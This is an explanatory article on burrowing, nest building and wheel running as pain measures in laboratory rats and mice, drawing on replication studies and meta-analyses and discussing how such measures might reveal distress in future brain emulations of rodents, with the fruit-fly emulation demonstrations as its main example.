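# Burrowing, nest building and other home-cage behaviour as signs of pain in emulated rodents

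## What are these behaviours, and why look for them in an emulated rodent?

Rats and mice dig, build nests, groom themselves and run on wheels without any reward, and they tend to do less of all this when they are in pain. Pain researchers use the decline as a measure of pain because they can observe it without prodding the animal. In a typical experiment, described in *Comparison of Burrowing and Stimuli-Evoked Pain Behaviors as End-Points in Rat Models*, Muralidharan, Kuo and colleagues (2016) put rats one at a time into a cage with a plastic tube, 32 cm long and closed at one end, that held 2 kg of smooth gravel. They left the room for an hour, then weighed the gravel each rat had moved out of the tube. The rats had five days of practice first, and 11 of the 30 dug too little to stay in the study. Of the other 19, 11 got an injection of complete Freund's adjuvant (CFA), an irritant that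 inflames a paw for days, and 8 got salt water. From day 2 to day 10, the rats with an inflamed paw moved significantly less gravel, while the salt-water rats dug about as much as before.

The same measure might one day be useful for emulated rodents. Some neuroscientists hope to copy whole nervous systems into computers, starting with small animals, and a copied mouse or rat could conceivably be in a bad state without anyone intending it. Nobody has yet copied a rodent this way. What we could learn from its digging depends largely on how digging works in live rodents, and there is already plenty of evidence about that.

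### Pain and the tests for it

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Sensory neurons respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue, and send signals to the spinal cord and brain. Pain is the unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that often follows. Deuis, Dvorakova and Vetter (2017), in *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents*, stress the difference because a rodent cannot report what it feels. An experimenter has to infer pain from behaviour, such as a paw jerk or a rat staying in its corner. Deuis and colleagues also hold that researchers must assume animals can feel pain unless there is evidence to the contrary. Distress is a wider term than pain and covers any negative state that the animal fails to relieve, so fear or illness can cause it as well as injury.

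Spontaneous pain is ongoing pain without any stimulus from an experimenter, such as the aching, burning or shooting pain that patients describe. An evoked test applies a stimulus and records the reaction. In the standard example, the von Frey test, the animal stands on a mesh floor while the experimenter pushes a thin filament against the sole of its hind paw until the filament buckles. Each filament buckles at a set force (roughly 6 to 98 millinewtons for those used on rats). Pulling the paw away, licking it or shaking it counts as a response. In one version of the test, the experimenter switches to a lighter filament after each response and a heavier one after each failure to estimate the force that gets a response half the time.

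That threshold describes how the rat responds when something presses on its paw. A rat with a very low threshold could still be comfortable as long as nothing touched the paw, and a rat with a constant dull ache could have a normal threshold. In the gravel experiment, the inflamed paws stayed over-sensitive to pressure until the study ended on day 14, several days after the significant drop in digging had ended. The ongoing pain may have faded while the tenderness remained, but with eleven rats, the study could easily have missed a small remaining drop in digging.

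There are other reasons to distrust evoked tests as a guide to ongoing pain. The spinal cord can pull a paw away without the brain, and Cobos and Portillo-Salido (2013), in *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, argue that a reflex is a very poor measure of an experience that disrupts sleep, mood and daily activity in human patients. They think this may be part of why so few promising painkillers make it from rodents to the clinic. Tappe-Theodor and Kuner (2014), in *Studying ongoing and spontaneous pain in rodents*, add that laboratories prefer short tests during the day, when rodents are less active, whereas spontaneous pain fluctuates and needs to be observed over whole days and nights.

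Deuis and colleagues note that pain that seems spontaneous might be evoked by a stimulus nobody has identified. Gravel against a sore paw is an obvious candidate, so even the burrowing test may pick up some evoked pain.

### The four behaviours

Researchers call behaviour pain-depressed if it becomes rarer or weaker when the animal is in pain. *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment; the Importance of Translatability and Bidirectional Research* lists burrowing, nesting, grooming and wheel running as pain-depressed behaviours, but notes that some research groups found no such change in mice with nerve injuries.

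**Burrowing.** Digging is innate in rats and mice, probably because a burrow protects them from predators. In the burrowing test, an experimenter fills a tube with gravel, sand or food and weighs how much the animal clears in a set time. *Cross-centre replication of suppressed burrowing behaviour* reproduced the pain-related drop in burrowing in rats across several laboratories. The test appears to be less sensitive in mice (*WERF Endometriosis Phenome and Biobanking Harmonisation Project for Experimental Models*).

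**Nest building.** A mouse given a pad of pressed cotton or strips of paper will usually shred the material and pull it into a cup or dome by morning. The nest keeps the mouse warm and hidden. Experimenters rate its shape and completeness with a nest score, usually on a scale from untouched material to a full dome.

**Grooming.** Healthy rodents spend much of their waking time licking their fur and wiping their faces with their forepaws. An animal in pain may neglect its coat in general but lick the sore spot more, so total grooming time alone can mislead. Deuis and colleagues count extra grooming of an affected area as a pain-like behaviour.

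**Wheel running.** Many rodents run long distances at night if their cage has a wheel. A counter on the axle records the turns, so nobody has to be present.

All four measures need a baseline of how much a healthy animal shows the behaviour in the same surroundings. They are also not specific to pain. Brain damage, inflammation and immune activation all affect digging, and Muralidharan and colleagues note that many researchers therefore treat it as a sign of general well-being, not of pain alone.

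### Emulations, bodies and habitats

An emulation is a simulation of a particular animal's nervous system, built from its measured structure and meant to work as the original does. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and computational neuroscientist quoted in Taylor & Francis's *Can software suffer?* (2014), described scanning one brain in detail and writing a software model of its physiology so faithful that, when run, it would have essentially the same internal causal structure as the brain.

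A brain with nothing to move or sense would not do much. *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Gizmodo's account of a talk by Sandberg, states that any emulated brain will need an emulated body in a simulated environment. The virtual body has joints and senses, and the emulation moves it. The virtual habitat is everything around the body, including the ground, objects, temperature and light.

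A trained controller can also move a virtual body without emulating a brain. It is an artificial network that engineers fit by machine learning until the body moves like a real animal. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one for fruit flies. Researchers recorded how real flies walk and fly, trained a network to copy the motions, and let the network drive the body. The result looks very much like a fly but contains no copy of a fly's brain. If someone trained a controller on recordings of lame rats, the virtual rat would presumably dig less, but only because the rats in the recordings did.

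Rats and mice already have virtual bodies with trained controllers to move them, but no emulated brains. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* still described the group's work on the wiring of fish and mice as ongoing. To get an idea of what an emulated animal might be like, we have to look at flies.

### What the fly demonstrations amount to

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself when dust built up on it, then walked on and ate. The Decoder reported the company's claim under the title *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon describes the work much more modestly in its own technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

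Eon's team mostly joined together parts that other groups had published. The brain is a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, which Philip Shiu and colleagues built from a fly connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which). Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The body has 87 joints and runs in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds the program goes round a loop:

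1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model computes how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads off a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "go faster".
4. The body moves, which changes what it senses next.

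The connectome accounts for only part of the emulated fly's grooming. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the activity passes through the mapped connections to descending neurons that trigger grooming in real flies. But the leg movements come from controllers that engineers trained to imitate flies, and the team set by hand how strongly a given stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how strongly the descending neurons drive the body. Eon concedes that such settings can be "somewhat arbitrarily chosen". If this fly began to groom less, the hand-set values would be the first thing to check.

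Eon Systems lists further gaps. The program uses only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and activity in its visual system has little influence on what the simulated fly does. Most important here, the program largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes. A real fly reacts differently to the same sugar depending on whether it is hungry. The rats with inflamed paws dug less for more than a week because something about their condition had changed, and a model without internal states has hardly anything that could change like that.

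A better map was published in September. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) describes 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. It is the first map of a fly's brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck. The nerve cord does roughly the job of a spinal cord, and Eon's fly doesn't have one. Researchers can use the new map to follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs.

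The public also had access to the data, and within days people were posting videos on social media of flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom and trading cryptocurrency. Some people worried that the flies were being tortured. Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, examined the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it was overtrained on a single track and could not cope with others, so it was barely using what it saw. Other projects added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself by machine learning, so the behaviour came from the training. Mineault thinks that building a full loop through an intact connectome is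 still a research problem.

His deeper objection concerns the map, and it applies to Eon's fly as well. A connectome can be written as a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to

$$w_{ij} = c\,A_{ij}$$

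where $c$ is one constant for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. Real synapses differ in strength and delay, and real neurons differ in their electrical properties, and the map records none of this. It is rather surprising that the model gets feeding and grooming roughly right anyway. Mineault puts the success of such models partly down to the fly, whose wiring is much the same from one individual to the next and drives most of what the brain does. In the mammalian cortex, learning has a much larger share. A mouse emulation that started from synapse counts alone would probably be further from its original than Eon's fly is.

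Mineault also states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. That may well be right, but it is a stronger claim than "these are not uploads", and it does not follow from the missing synapse strengths alone.

### The simulated tail

Suppose the technical problems were solved, and Sandberg put on virtual-reality gloves, reached into a simulated cage and pinched a simulated rat's tail. "Is this as bad as doing this to a real rat?" he asked in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. People may well face this question in practice. According to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of another of his talks, a perfect software copy would be the ideal laboratory animal, and some of the experiments people would want to run on it are painful.

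Sandberg has two grounds for taking the pinch seriously. The first concerns the person who does it. He writes in his 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations*, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that "the same cruel impulse is present" whether the tail is biological or simulated. This would hold even if the emulation felt nothing. The second comes from the definition of an emulation. If the program has the same causal structure as a rat's brain, and that structure is what makes a rat suffer, then the program suffers too. Someone who thinks that suffering requires living tissue will reject the second "if", and Sandberg doesn't claim to have proved it. He calls the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes to judge their treatment by analogy with the real animal's.

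A pinch is an evoked test, however, so the experimenter knows when to look for a reaction. Distress that nobody intended would be much harder to notice. Sandberg warns that early scans of human brains may be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations. A rat emulation with the wrong synapse strengths might be in something like constant pain with no injury to its virtual body. Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer, and he thinks the first really useful evidence may come from asking an emulated human. Rats can't answer such questions, so researchers watch what live rats do when nobody disturbs them, and the same approach is worth considering for an emulated one.

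These behaviours can only indicate pain if the habitat lets the emulated rat perform them. A rat on a hard, flat virtual floor will clear no gravel whether it is well or not, and a rat without nest material will always get the lowest nest score. Cobos and Portillo-Salido suggest that bedding, enrichment and handling in real cages, which papers often fail to report, may explain why laboratories disagree about whether lasting pain reduces movement in the home cage. In a virtual habitat, programmers have to supply every such detail, including the air temperature and the time it gets dark, so they need to work out what the habitat must contain before they can interpret a drop in digging.

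## How well does reduced burrowing track pain in live rats and mice?

On average, rats in pain burrow less than healthy rats, and laboratories in several countries have reproduced the difference. Telling whether a particular rat is in pain from its burrowing is much harder, because healthy rats vary widely in how much they burrow. In mice, whether pain reduces burrowing seems to depend on the cause of the pain. An emulated rodent might be the only one of its kind, so evidence about individual animals matters at least as much as group averages.

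### The test and where it came from

The burrowing test began as a way to study prion disease, which gradually destroys the brain. Deacon and colleagues used it for this in 2001, as Shepherd, Cloud and colleagues (2018) recount in *Deficits in Burrowing Behaviors*. In 2010, Jirkof and colleagues tried it on mice that had just had abdominal surgery. In 2012, Andrews and colleagues reported that rats burrowed less after a nerve injury or during painful inflammation, and most later work on rats builds on that paper.

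Wodarski, Delaney and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-centre replication of suppressed burrowing behaviour as an ethologically relevant pain outcome*, set out a standard version for rats:

1. The experimenter fills a tube, 32 cm long and 10 cm wide, with 2,500 g of gravel or sand and puts it in an empty cage with the open end 6 cm above the floor.
2. On two or three training days, the rats dig in pairs for an hour or two. If a pair digs little, the experimenter swaps one of them for a rat from a pair that digs well.
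3. Each rat then gets an hour alone with a full tube. The experimenter weighs the tube before and after, and does this on one to three days to get a baseline.
4. The experimenter sorts the rats into groups with similar average baselines and injects CFA into one hind paw of each rat in the pain group.
5. Every rat gets the same hour alone with the tube 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10 days later.

Most laboratories keep food and water out of the cage during that hour because either could distract the rats. The result is a weight in grams, so observers don't have to judge whether a twitch counts as a response.

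### The same experiment in eight laboratories

Wodarski and colleagues organised 11 studies at 8 centres, five of them run by drug companies and three by universities. Of the 249 male rats, 104 got CFA, 96 got a sham injection and 49 got no injection. Before any injections, the rats dug out 1,113 g on average. One day after injection, the CFA rats' digging had fallen by 374 g, or about a third (95% confidence interval 269 to 479 g). It then recovered gradually, but the combined data still showed a small drop on day 10.

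The separate studies were less consistent. Seven of the 11 found significantly less digging one day after CFA. At Boehringer Ingelheim, rats with CFA dug 740 g less than at baseline, while both control groups stayed within 60 g of theirs. At the University of Manchester, rats with CFA dug 392 g more than at baseline, while untreated rats dug only 15 g more. Heidelberg University found a small drop that could easily have been due to chance.

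Small groups probably explain some of the failures. The organisers calculated that seven rats per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 950 g in the amount burrowed, which a pilot experiment had found, but the real effect was much smaller. Two of the studies had only four rats per group, which is very few given how much rats vary.

Blinding was also difficult. CFA can look yellowish and is thicker than salt water, so the person injecting it could often tell which syringe was which. In seven studies, swollen paws might have revealed the groups to the person measuring burrowing. Misreading a scale is unlikely to explain a 374 g difference, but someone who knows which rats are in pain might handle them differently, and Wodarski and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect.

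Forty-nine of the 249 rats, about a fifth, had cleared less than 500 g on average before injection. Some researchers exclude such rats from their studies. Muralidharan and colleagues, using a similar threshold, excluded 9 of 46 in a second experiment on nerve injury, a smaller share than in their inflammation experiment. *WERF Endometriosis Phenome and Biobanking Harmonisation Project for Experimental Models* gives a lower figure of one or two in 20. When Wodarski and colleagues left the poor burrowers out of the analysis, the average decrease grew to 498 g, but the remaining rats had started from a higher baseline of 1,329 g, so the proportion hardly changed. They recommend keeping every rat in, since excluding animals from small groups can bias the result.

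The study shows that an inflamed paw reduces burrowing in most laboratories, but because none of these rats got a painkiller as part of the test, it can't show by itself that pain is the reason. A swollen foot might make digging awkward, or the rat might feel ill.

### Nerve injuries and the pooled evidence

In their second experiment, Muralidharan and colleagues studied pain from nerve injury rather than inflammation. They tied four loose threads around the sciatic nerve, the main nerve of the hind leg, in 21 rats, and performed the same operation without the threads on another 16. The rats with tied nerves dug significantly less from day 3 until the experiment ended on day 14. Across both experiments, digging fell by 30 to 50%. The size of the drop varied a good deal between batches of injured rats, whereas paw sensitivity barely varied. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that a burrowing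 study needs more animals than a study of paw withdrawal.

Zhang, Barakat and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of studies in which burrowing behaviour was assessed*, combined 45 studies with 3,232 rodents. Their experiments used different tubes and substrates, so they expressed each result as a standardised mean difference (SMD):

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

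The numerator is the difference between the two group averages, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation within the groups. An SMD of −1 means animals in pain dig, on average, one standard deviation less than controls.

Inflammation and nerve injury reduced burrowing in rats, with a standardised mean difference (SMD) of −1.39 (confidence interval −1.78 to −1.01) across 33 comparisons. This is a large effect by the usual standards of behavioural research. Inflammation had a somewhat larger effect than nerve injury (−1.53 against −1.16), but the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that studies without an effect had gone unpublished, at least in this part of the evidence.

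However, the figure is probably too high for a rat on an ordinary day, because Zhang and colleagues used the day with the largest difference when a study had measured digging on several days. This favours days when the pain was worst and days when chance exaggerated the difference. All the rats in these 33 comparisons were male, so the figure may not apply to females. Reporting was also poor, with only 43% of all the reports in the review mentioning blinding.

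The strain of rat appeared to matter. Sprague-Dawley rats, the most common strain in these studies, had an SMD of −1.78, while the pooled results for Wistar and Wistar Hannover rats were not significant. I would not make much of this, since the very clear result at Boehringer Ingelheim came from Wistar Hannover rats, and Wodarski and colleagues saw no obvious difference between strains. Zhang and colleagues themselves say there is too little data on the other strains to compare them properly.

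Burrowing and paw sensitivity were only loosely related. In 12 comparisons on animals with nerve injuries, the filament test results accounted for about 14% of the variation in the burrowing results ($R^2$ = 0.14). Muralidharan and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure in individual rats and found a correlation on only one occasion, four or five days after CFA, and none in the rats with tied nerves.

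Some researchers take the poor correlation between burrowing and paw withdrawal as evidence that burrowing measures ongoing pain, while the filaments used to trigger withdrawal measure tenderness. That may be true, but two noisy measures of the same thing would also correlate poorly, and so would burrowing and paw withdrawal if burrowing had nothing to do with pain. A better test of whether burrowing reflects pain is to see if painkillers restore it.

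### Do painkillers bring the digging back?

If pain suppresses digging, an effective painkiller should restore it. Researchers call this analgesic reversal. Zhang and colleagues pooled 69 comparisons in which rats with painful conditions got either a drug or a dummy treatment. Overall, the drugs increased digging with an SMD of 0.58, but they differed widely:

| Treatment | Effect on digging (SMD) | 95% confidence interval |
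|---|---|---|
| Pregabalin, rats with painful conditions | 1.01 | 0.53 to 1.50 |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs, rats with painful conditions | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.11 |
| Morphine, rats with painful conditions | 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Gabapentin, rats with painful conditions | 0.13 | −0.43 to 0.69 |
| Opioids, healthy rats | −0.45 | −0.86 to −0.04 |

The last row shows that opioids such as morphine make healthy rats dig less, perhaps because they sedate them or affect their movement. In a rat in pain, the same dose may both relieve the pain and slow the rat down. Morphine still restored some digging, but tramadol, a weaker opioid, did not, and opioids as a group had no significant benefit. So if digging stays low after an opioid, the rat may still be in pain or may just be drowsy. If digging returns, that is fairly good evidence of pain relief, because sedation would have reduced digging.

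Ibuprofen gave the clearest results. Higher doses restored more digging in rats with painful conditions and did not reduce digging in healthy rats. Gabapentin's results are also informative, despite the poor average. Doctors prescribe it for nerve pain, and there is little evidence that it helps with inflammatory pain. It restored digging in rats with nerve injuries but not in rats with inflammation. A drug that only made rats more active would presumably have restored digging in both groups.

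According to *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment; the Importance of Translatability and Bidirectional Research*, gabapentin and pregabalin restore digging in rats with nerve injuries at about a tenth of the dose needed to make their paws less sensitive. These lower doses are similar to those given to human patients. The same review describes an exception in rats with severe chemically induced diabetes. These rats stopped digging, and digging alongside another rat helped but pregabalin did not, so the cause was probably something other than pain.

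Researchers and journals may leave disappointing experiments unpublished, which would make painkillers look more effective than they are. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill. Missing results tend to make a plot of effects against study size lopsided, so the method adds imaginary studies until the plot is balanced and then recalculates the average. For rats and mice together, it added 33 imaginary studies to the 107 real comparisons, and the average drug effect fell from 0.51 to almost zero (0.03).

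Zhang and colleagues doubt this correction, for good reasons. A separate statistical test found no lopsidedness in the plot. Most of the hypothetical studies added by the correction had statistically significant results, but insignificant results are the ones that usually go missing. Real differences between experiments can also make a plot lopsided, and this one combined effective drugs with sedating ones and with doses that were probably too high. I think 0.03 is too low, but the correction is still a reason not to rely on 0.51. The pattern for ibuprofen and gabapentin is better evidence that pain suppresses burrowing than any average over all the drugs.

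### Mice

Zhang and colleagues had too few data to calculate a pooled effect for mice alone. They found 22 comparisons with 413 mice, but these covered ten kinds of painful disease and six substrates. Even nerve injury, the most common kind, accounted for only five comparisons.

The experiments by Shepherd and colleagues are among the most careful on mice. They gave each mouse a small tube with 50 g of the same corncob bedding that it had in its home cage. Healthy mice cleared about 90% of it from a red tube within 15 minutes (the colour matters because mice prefer the dark). The researchers then compared three conditions that all make a mouse's paws more sensitive to touch:

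- **Nerve injury.** Mice dug significantly less after the researchers cut two of the three branches of the sciatic nerve. Gabapentin restored their digging and had no effect on mice that had gone through a sham operation.
- **Inflammation.** An injection of CFA in one hind paw made no difference to digging in males or females.
- **Migraine.** Five injections of nitroglycerin, a drug that causes migraine-like symptoms, made no difference either.

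Six days after the nerve injury, the mice with the most sensitive paws also dug the least. The correlation was −0.85 in 12 males and −0.90 in 8 females, far stronger than the pooled data or the rats of Muralidharan and colleagues would suggest. With daily tests, however, the males were digging normally again by day 10, while their paws were still over-sensitive. When the researchers repeated the experiment with tests only every five days, the injured mice dug less until at least day 25. The mice tested daily may have got used to the test or learned to dig without putting weight on the sore foot, and exercise can also dull pain.

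CFA had no effect in these mice, although it reduces digging in most experiments on rats. Shepherd and colleagues suggest that mice may respond differently, or that their dose was too low. I find the dose a weak explanation, because they injected 10 micrograms, against 100 to 150 in rats, and a mouse weighs only about a tenth as much as a rat. Their suggestion that light, familiar bedding may be too easy to move seems more promising. If a healthy mouse can empty nearly the whole tube in 15 minutes, a mouse with a moderately sore paw may manage it too. Heavier material might have revealed a difference.

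Recent experiments on mice haven't done much to clarify how well reduced burrowing tracks pain. In *CBD Promotes Structural and Functional Epithelial Restoration and Alleviates Inflammation*, some mice with inflamed bladders received cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis. Digging declined to about 84% of baseline with cannabidiol and 75% without it, and the two groups never differed significantly. Either the drug relieved little of the pain or the test was too insensitive to detect the relief.

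Painkillers can also reduce digging in sick mice. In *Improving pain management for murine orthotopic xenograft models of acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, mice with leukaemia dug significantly less during the first days on metamizole, a common painkiller in some countries, but not on tramadol. Metamizole is unlikely to have made their pain worse, so it probably reduced digging in some other way. *Suitability of prolonged meloxicam treatment in mice seems limited* also lists an effect on home-cage behaviour among the drawbacks of meloxicam, a widely used anti-inflammatory. Tests that infer pain from whether a painkiller restores normal behaviour therefore need to include healthy animals given the same drug.

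### Judging a single animal

All the averages so far compare groups. To see what they imply for one rat, suppose that digging follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in healthy rats and in rats in pain, with the same spread in both, and that the averages are 1.39 standard deviations apart. Now pick one rat at random from each group. The difference between two such rats has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ times the spread within a group, so the probability that the rat in pain digs less is

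$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.39}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.98) \approx 0.84$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The rat in pain would dig less about 84% of the time.

That calculation assumes that we have two rats and know that exactly one is in pain. Usually we have one rat and want to know which group it belongs to. The natural rule is to put a cut-off halfway between the two averages and call every rat below it a rat in pain. Each average is then 0.695 standard deviations from the cut-off, and the rule gets

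$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.39}{2}\right) = \Phi(0.695) \approx 0.76$$

or about 76% of each group right. It would miss about one in four rats in pain and raise a false alarm for about one in four healthy rats. With the two ends of the confidence interval in place of 1.39, the share of correct answers ranges from 69% to 81%.

False alarms become a bigger problem when pain is rare. Suppose that 10 rats in a colony of 100 are in pain. About 8 of them would fall below the cut-off, but so would about 22 of the 90 healthy rats. Only about a quarter of the rats below the cut-off would be in pain.

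Even 76% is probably too high, because the SMD of −1.39 comes from the days with the largest effects. The eight-laboratory study allows a rough check. Wodarski and colleagues planned its group sizes assuming a standard deviation of about 549 g. A drop of 374 g is only about 0.7 standard deviations, so a midpoint cut-off would classify about 63% of rats correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Both percentages also assume that burrowing follows a bell curve, which it doesn't. Individual baselines in that study ranged from 0 to 2,286 g, and a rat that never burrows can't show a reduction.

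Comparing each rat with its own baseline should help, because a rat that normally digs little would then not be mistaken for one in pain. But healthy rats' burrowing also varies from day to day. In one of the studies at Imperial College London, four rats that had received no injection dug 670 g less than at baseline on the first test day, almost as large a drop as in the four rats with CFA. In Manchester, eight rats with sham injections were digging 991 g more than at baseline after a week. Changes of that size could hide the effect of real pain or be mistaken for it.

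Some researchers have nevertheless looked for a cut-off that works for individual animals. *Burrowing behavior is a potential non-invasive proxy for lesion development* describes mice with transplanted tissue that imitates endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The researchers weighed the food pellets each mouse moved overnight and calculated a cut-off for each strain to distinguish mice with lesions from mice without. A cut-off fitted to one set of mice will usually do worse on new ones. These cut-offs also detect lesions, and a mouse can have lesions without being in much pain.

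Repeated tests on the same animal would average out some of the daily variation, but the tests need to be some days apart because daily testing eliminated the decline in burrowing in Shepherd and colleagues' injured mice.

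## How well do nest building, grooming and wheel running track it?

A nest or a running wheel can stay in the cage, so researchers can check it every day without moving the animal. Nest building and wheel running both seem to track pain less well than burrowing does in rats. Surgery usually makes mice build worse nests, but painkillers often fail to improve them. Inflammation and migraine-like pain reduce wheel running for a few hours or days, whereas nerve injury usually has no effect. The evidence on grooming is weakest, because pain can make an animal groom less or more.

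### Measuring a nest

The most common measure is the nest score, which experimenters usually give some hours after providing fresh material. *Lidocaine and bupivacaine as part of multimodal pain management* (Durst, Arras and colleagues, 2021) used a six-point scale and scored each nest several times over 24 hours. *Grimace scale, burrowing, and nest building for the assessment of post-surgical pain* (Aulehner, Leenaars and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 20 studies of nest building in mice after surgery. These studies used at least seven scales, from 0–1 to 0–6, and materials as different as cotton, wood wool and hay, so a score of 3 in one laboratory may mean a much better nest than a 3 in another.

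A quicker test takes ten minutes. The experimenter puts a few extra strips of paper in a cage that already has a nest, and the mouse passes if it has added them to the nest by the end. This only works if healthy mice usually pass, and those of Durst and colleagues hardly ever did. Before any procedure, females passed in 3 of 120 observations and males in 13 of 120, which left very little room for a decline. Afterwards, females never passed and males passed twice. The test seems to have worked better elsewhere. Four of the five studies in Aulehner and colleagues' review that used it found that surgery affected nesting, although some of them also relied on other measures of the nest.

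Weighing avoids having to judge a nest at all. Garner, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Ketoprofen and Morphine on Pain-Related Depression of Nestlet Shredding*, hung a cotton square from the wire lid of the cage with a binder clip. To get nest material, the mouse had to rear up and pull pieces off. The researchers weighed what was still hanging and calculated

$$\text{percentage removed} = 100 \times \frac{w_0 - w_t}{w_0}$$

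where $w_0$ is the weight of the square at the start and $w_t$ its weight after $t$ minutes. Untreated mice removed more than two-thirds of the cotton within half an hour.

Garner and colleagues developed this method because they were unhappy with one they had used before, in which the experimenter puts a piece of cotton in each of six zones of the cage floor and counts how many zones the mouse clears. Some untreated mice had built what looked like good nests but scored badly because the nest overlapped four zones. Others had gathered the cotton and then spread it out again. In the new method, a mouse can't put cotton back on the lid, so the weight there only goes down. But shredding is only the first step of building a nest, and a mouse that shredded all the cotton and then left it lying around would look healthy.

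### Nests after surgery

Most of the mouse studies that Aulehner and colleagues reviewed used surgery that opened the abdomen. All eight studies that compared each mouse's nesting before and after surgery found an effect, as did seven of the ten that compared mice that had surgery with a separate control group. The methods varied too much for Aulehner and colleagues to average the results, so we know how many studies found an effect but not how large it was. Fewer than half of the nesting studies reported that the person scoring the nests didn't know which mice had had surgery. This is more worrying for nesting than for burrowing, because scorers have to judge the shape of a nest, whereas they can measure burrowing by weighing a tube of gravel.

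The results with painkillers are less convincing. Only three of the seven studies that tested a painkiller found any effect on nesting. In one of the other four, mice got the anti-inflammatory drug carprofen at 5 or 50 mg per kg of body weight, and neither dose made a difference. Aulehner and colleagues suggest that the drugs may have left the mice in considerable pain, that nest building may be so sensitive that even slight pain disrupts it, or that nest building may be a poor measure of pain.

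The only study in the review to measure nests, burrowing and facial expressions together makes the first explanation less likely, at least for the drugs it used. Researchers can rate a mouse's pain from its face using a grimace scale, which scores signs such as narrowed eyes and ear position. Tramadol and paracetamol in the drinking water affected burrowing and facial expressions after surgery but had no effect on the nests. If the drugs had been too weak to relieve the pain, burrowing and facial expressions should not have changed either.

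The experiment by Durst and colleagues suggests that something other than pain can affect the nest score more than pain does. Three groups of mice had minor abdominal surgery under general anaesthesia. One got local anaesthetics around the wound, another got paracetamol in its drinking water, and the third got both. A fourth group had general anaesthesia and paracetamol but no surgery. Each group had ten males and ten females.

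A day later, the mice that had surgery and local anaesthetics but no paracetamol had significantly better nests than every other group, including the mice with no wound. All four groups had been under general anaesthesia, so the anaesthesia can't explain the difference. Paracetamol is the most likely explanation. The researchers measured at least one mouse of each sex drinking more than six times the intended dose in a day, and paracetamol on its own also made the mice's faces look more pained. Whatever the reason, anyone using nest scores to pick out the wounded mice would have picked many of the wrong ones.

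There is hardly any evidence on nest building in rats. Aulehner and colleagues found only one study, in which the nests of female rats after skull surgery did not differ significantly from those of controls. Rats don't reliably build complex nests, so a poor nest would not be much cause for concern in an emulated rat.

### Painkillers and nest material

Garner and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of whether pain suppresses nesting. They injected dilute lactic acid into the abdomens of mice, which causes pain in the internal organs, and measured shredding over the next half hour. The stronger the acid, the less the mice shredded. Ketoprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, prevented the drop and had no significant effect on mice that were not given acid.

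They then tried ketoprofen on mice that were shredding less for a different reason. U69,593, a drug that acts on one type of opioid receptor, strongly reduces shredding without any painful injection. Ketoprofen did not counter this effect, so it doesn't simply get inactive mice to shred. The mice got ketoprofen half an hour before the acid, so the experiment shows that the drug can prevent the drop in shredding, but not that it can restore shredding once pain has suppressed it.

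Morphine gave a more complicated picture:

| Abdominal injection | Effect of morphine on shredding |
|---|---|
| None of the acid | 3.2 and 10 mg/kg reduced it |
| Weaker acid (0.18%) | 0.1 to 1 mg/kg prevented the drop |
| Stronger acid (0.32%) | No dose from 0.1 to 10 mg/kg helped |

The simplest explanation is that stronger pain requires a higher dose, and that the higher doses themselves stop mice from shredding. The posture needed to reach the material may also matter. The stronger acid almost stopped mice from shredding material from the lid, but when another team had earlier put cotton on the floor, mice given the same acid still did some nesting, and morphine helped them. So how hard the material is to reach can determine whether a painkiller appears to work.

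Painkillers did much worse in Cheatham, Muchhala and colleagues (2021), *Morphine Exacerbates Experimental Colitis-Induced Depression of Nesting in Mice*. The researchers inflamed the colons of male mice with a chemical irritant and counted cleared zones every day for a week. Nesting was lowest on day 3 and had recovered by day 7. Neither of the two ketoprofen doses made an overall difference. In healthy mice, 3.2 mg/kg of morphine a day reduced nesting at first, but the effect wore off within days. In mice with colitis, the same dose deepened the deficit, and they still had not recovered on day 7.

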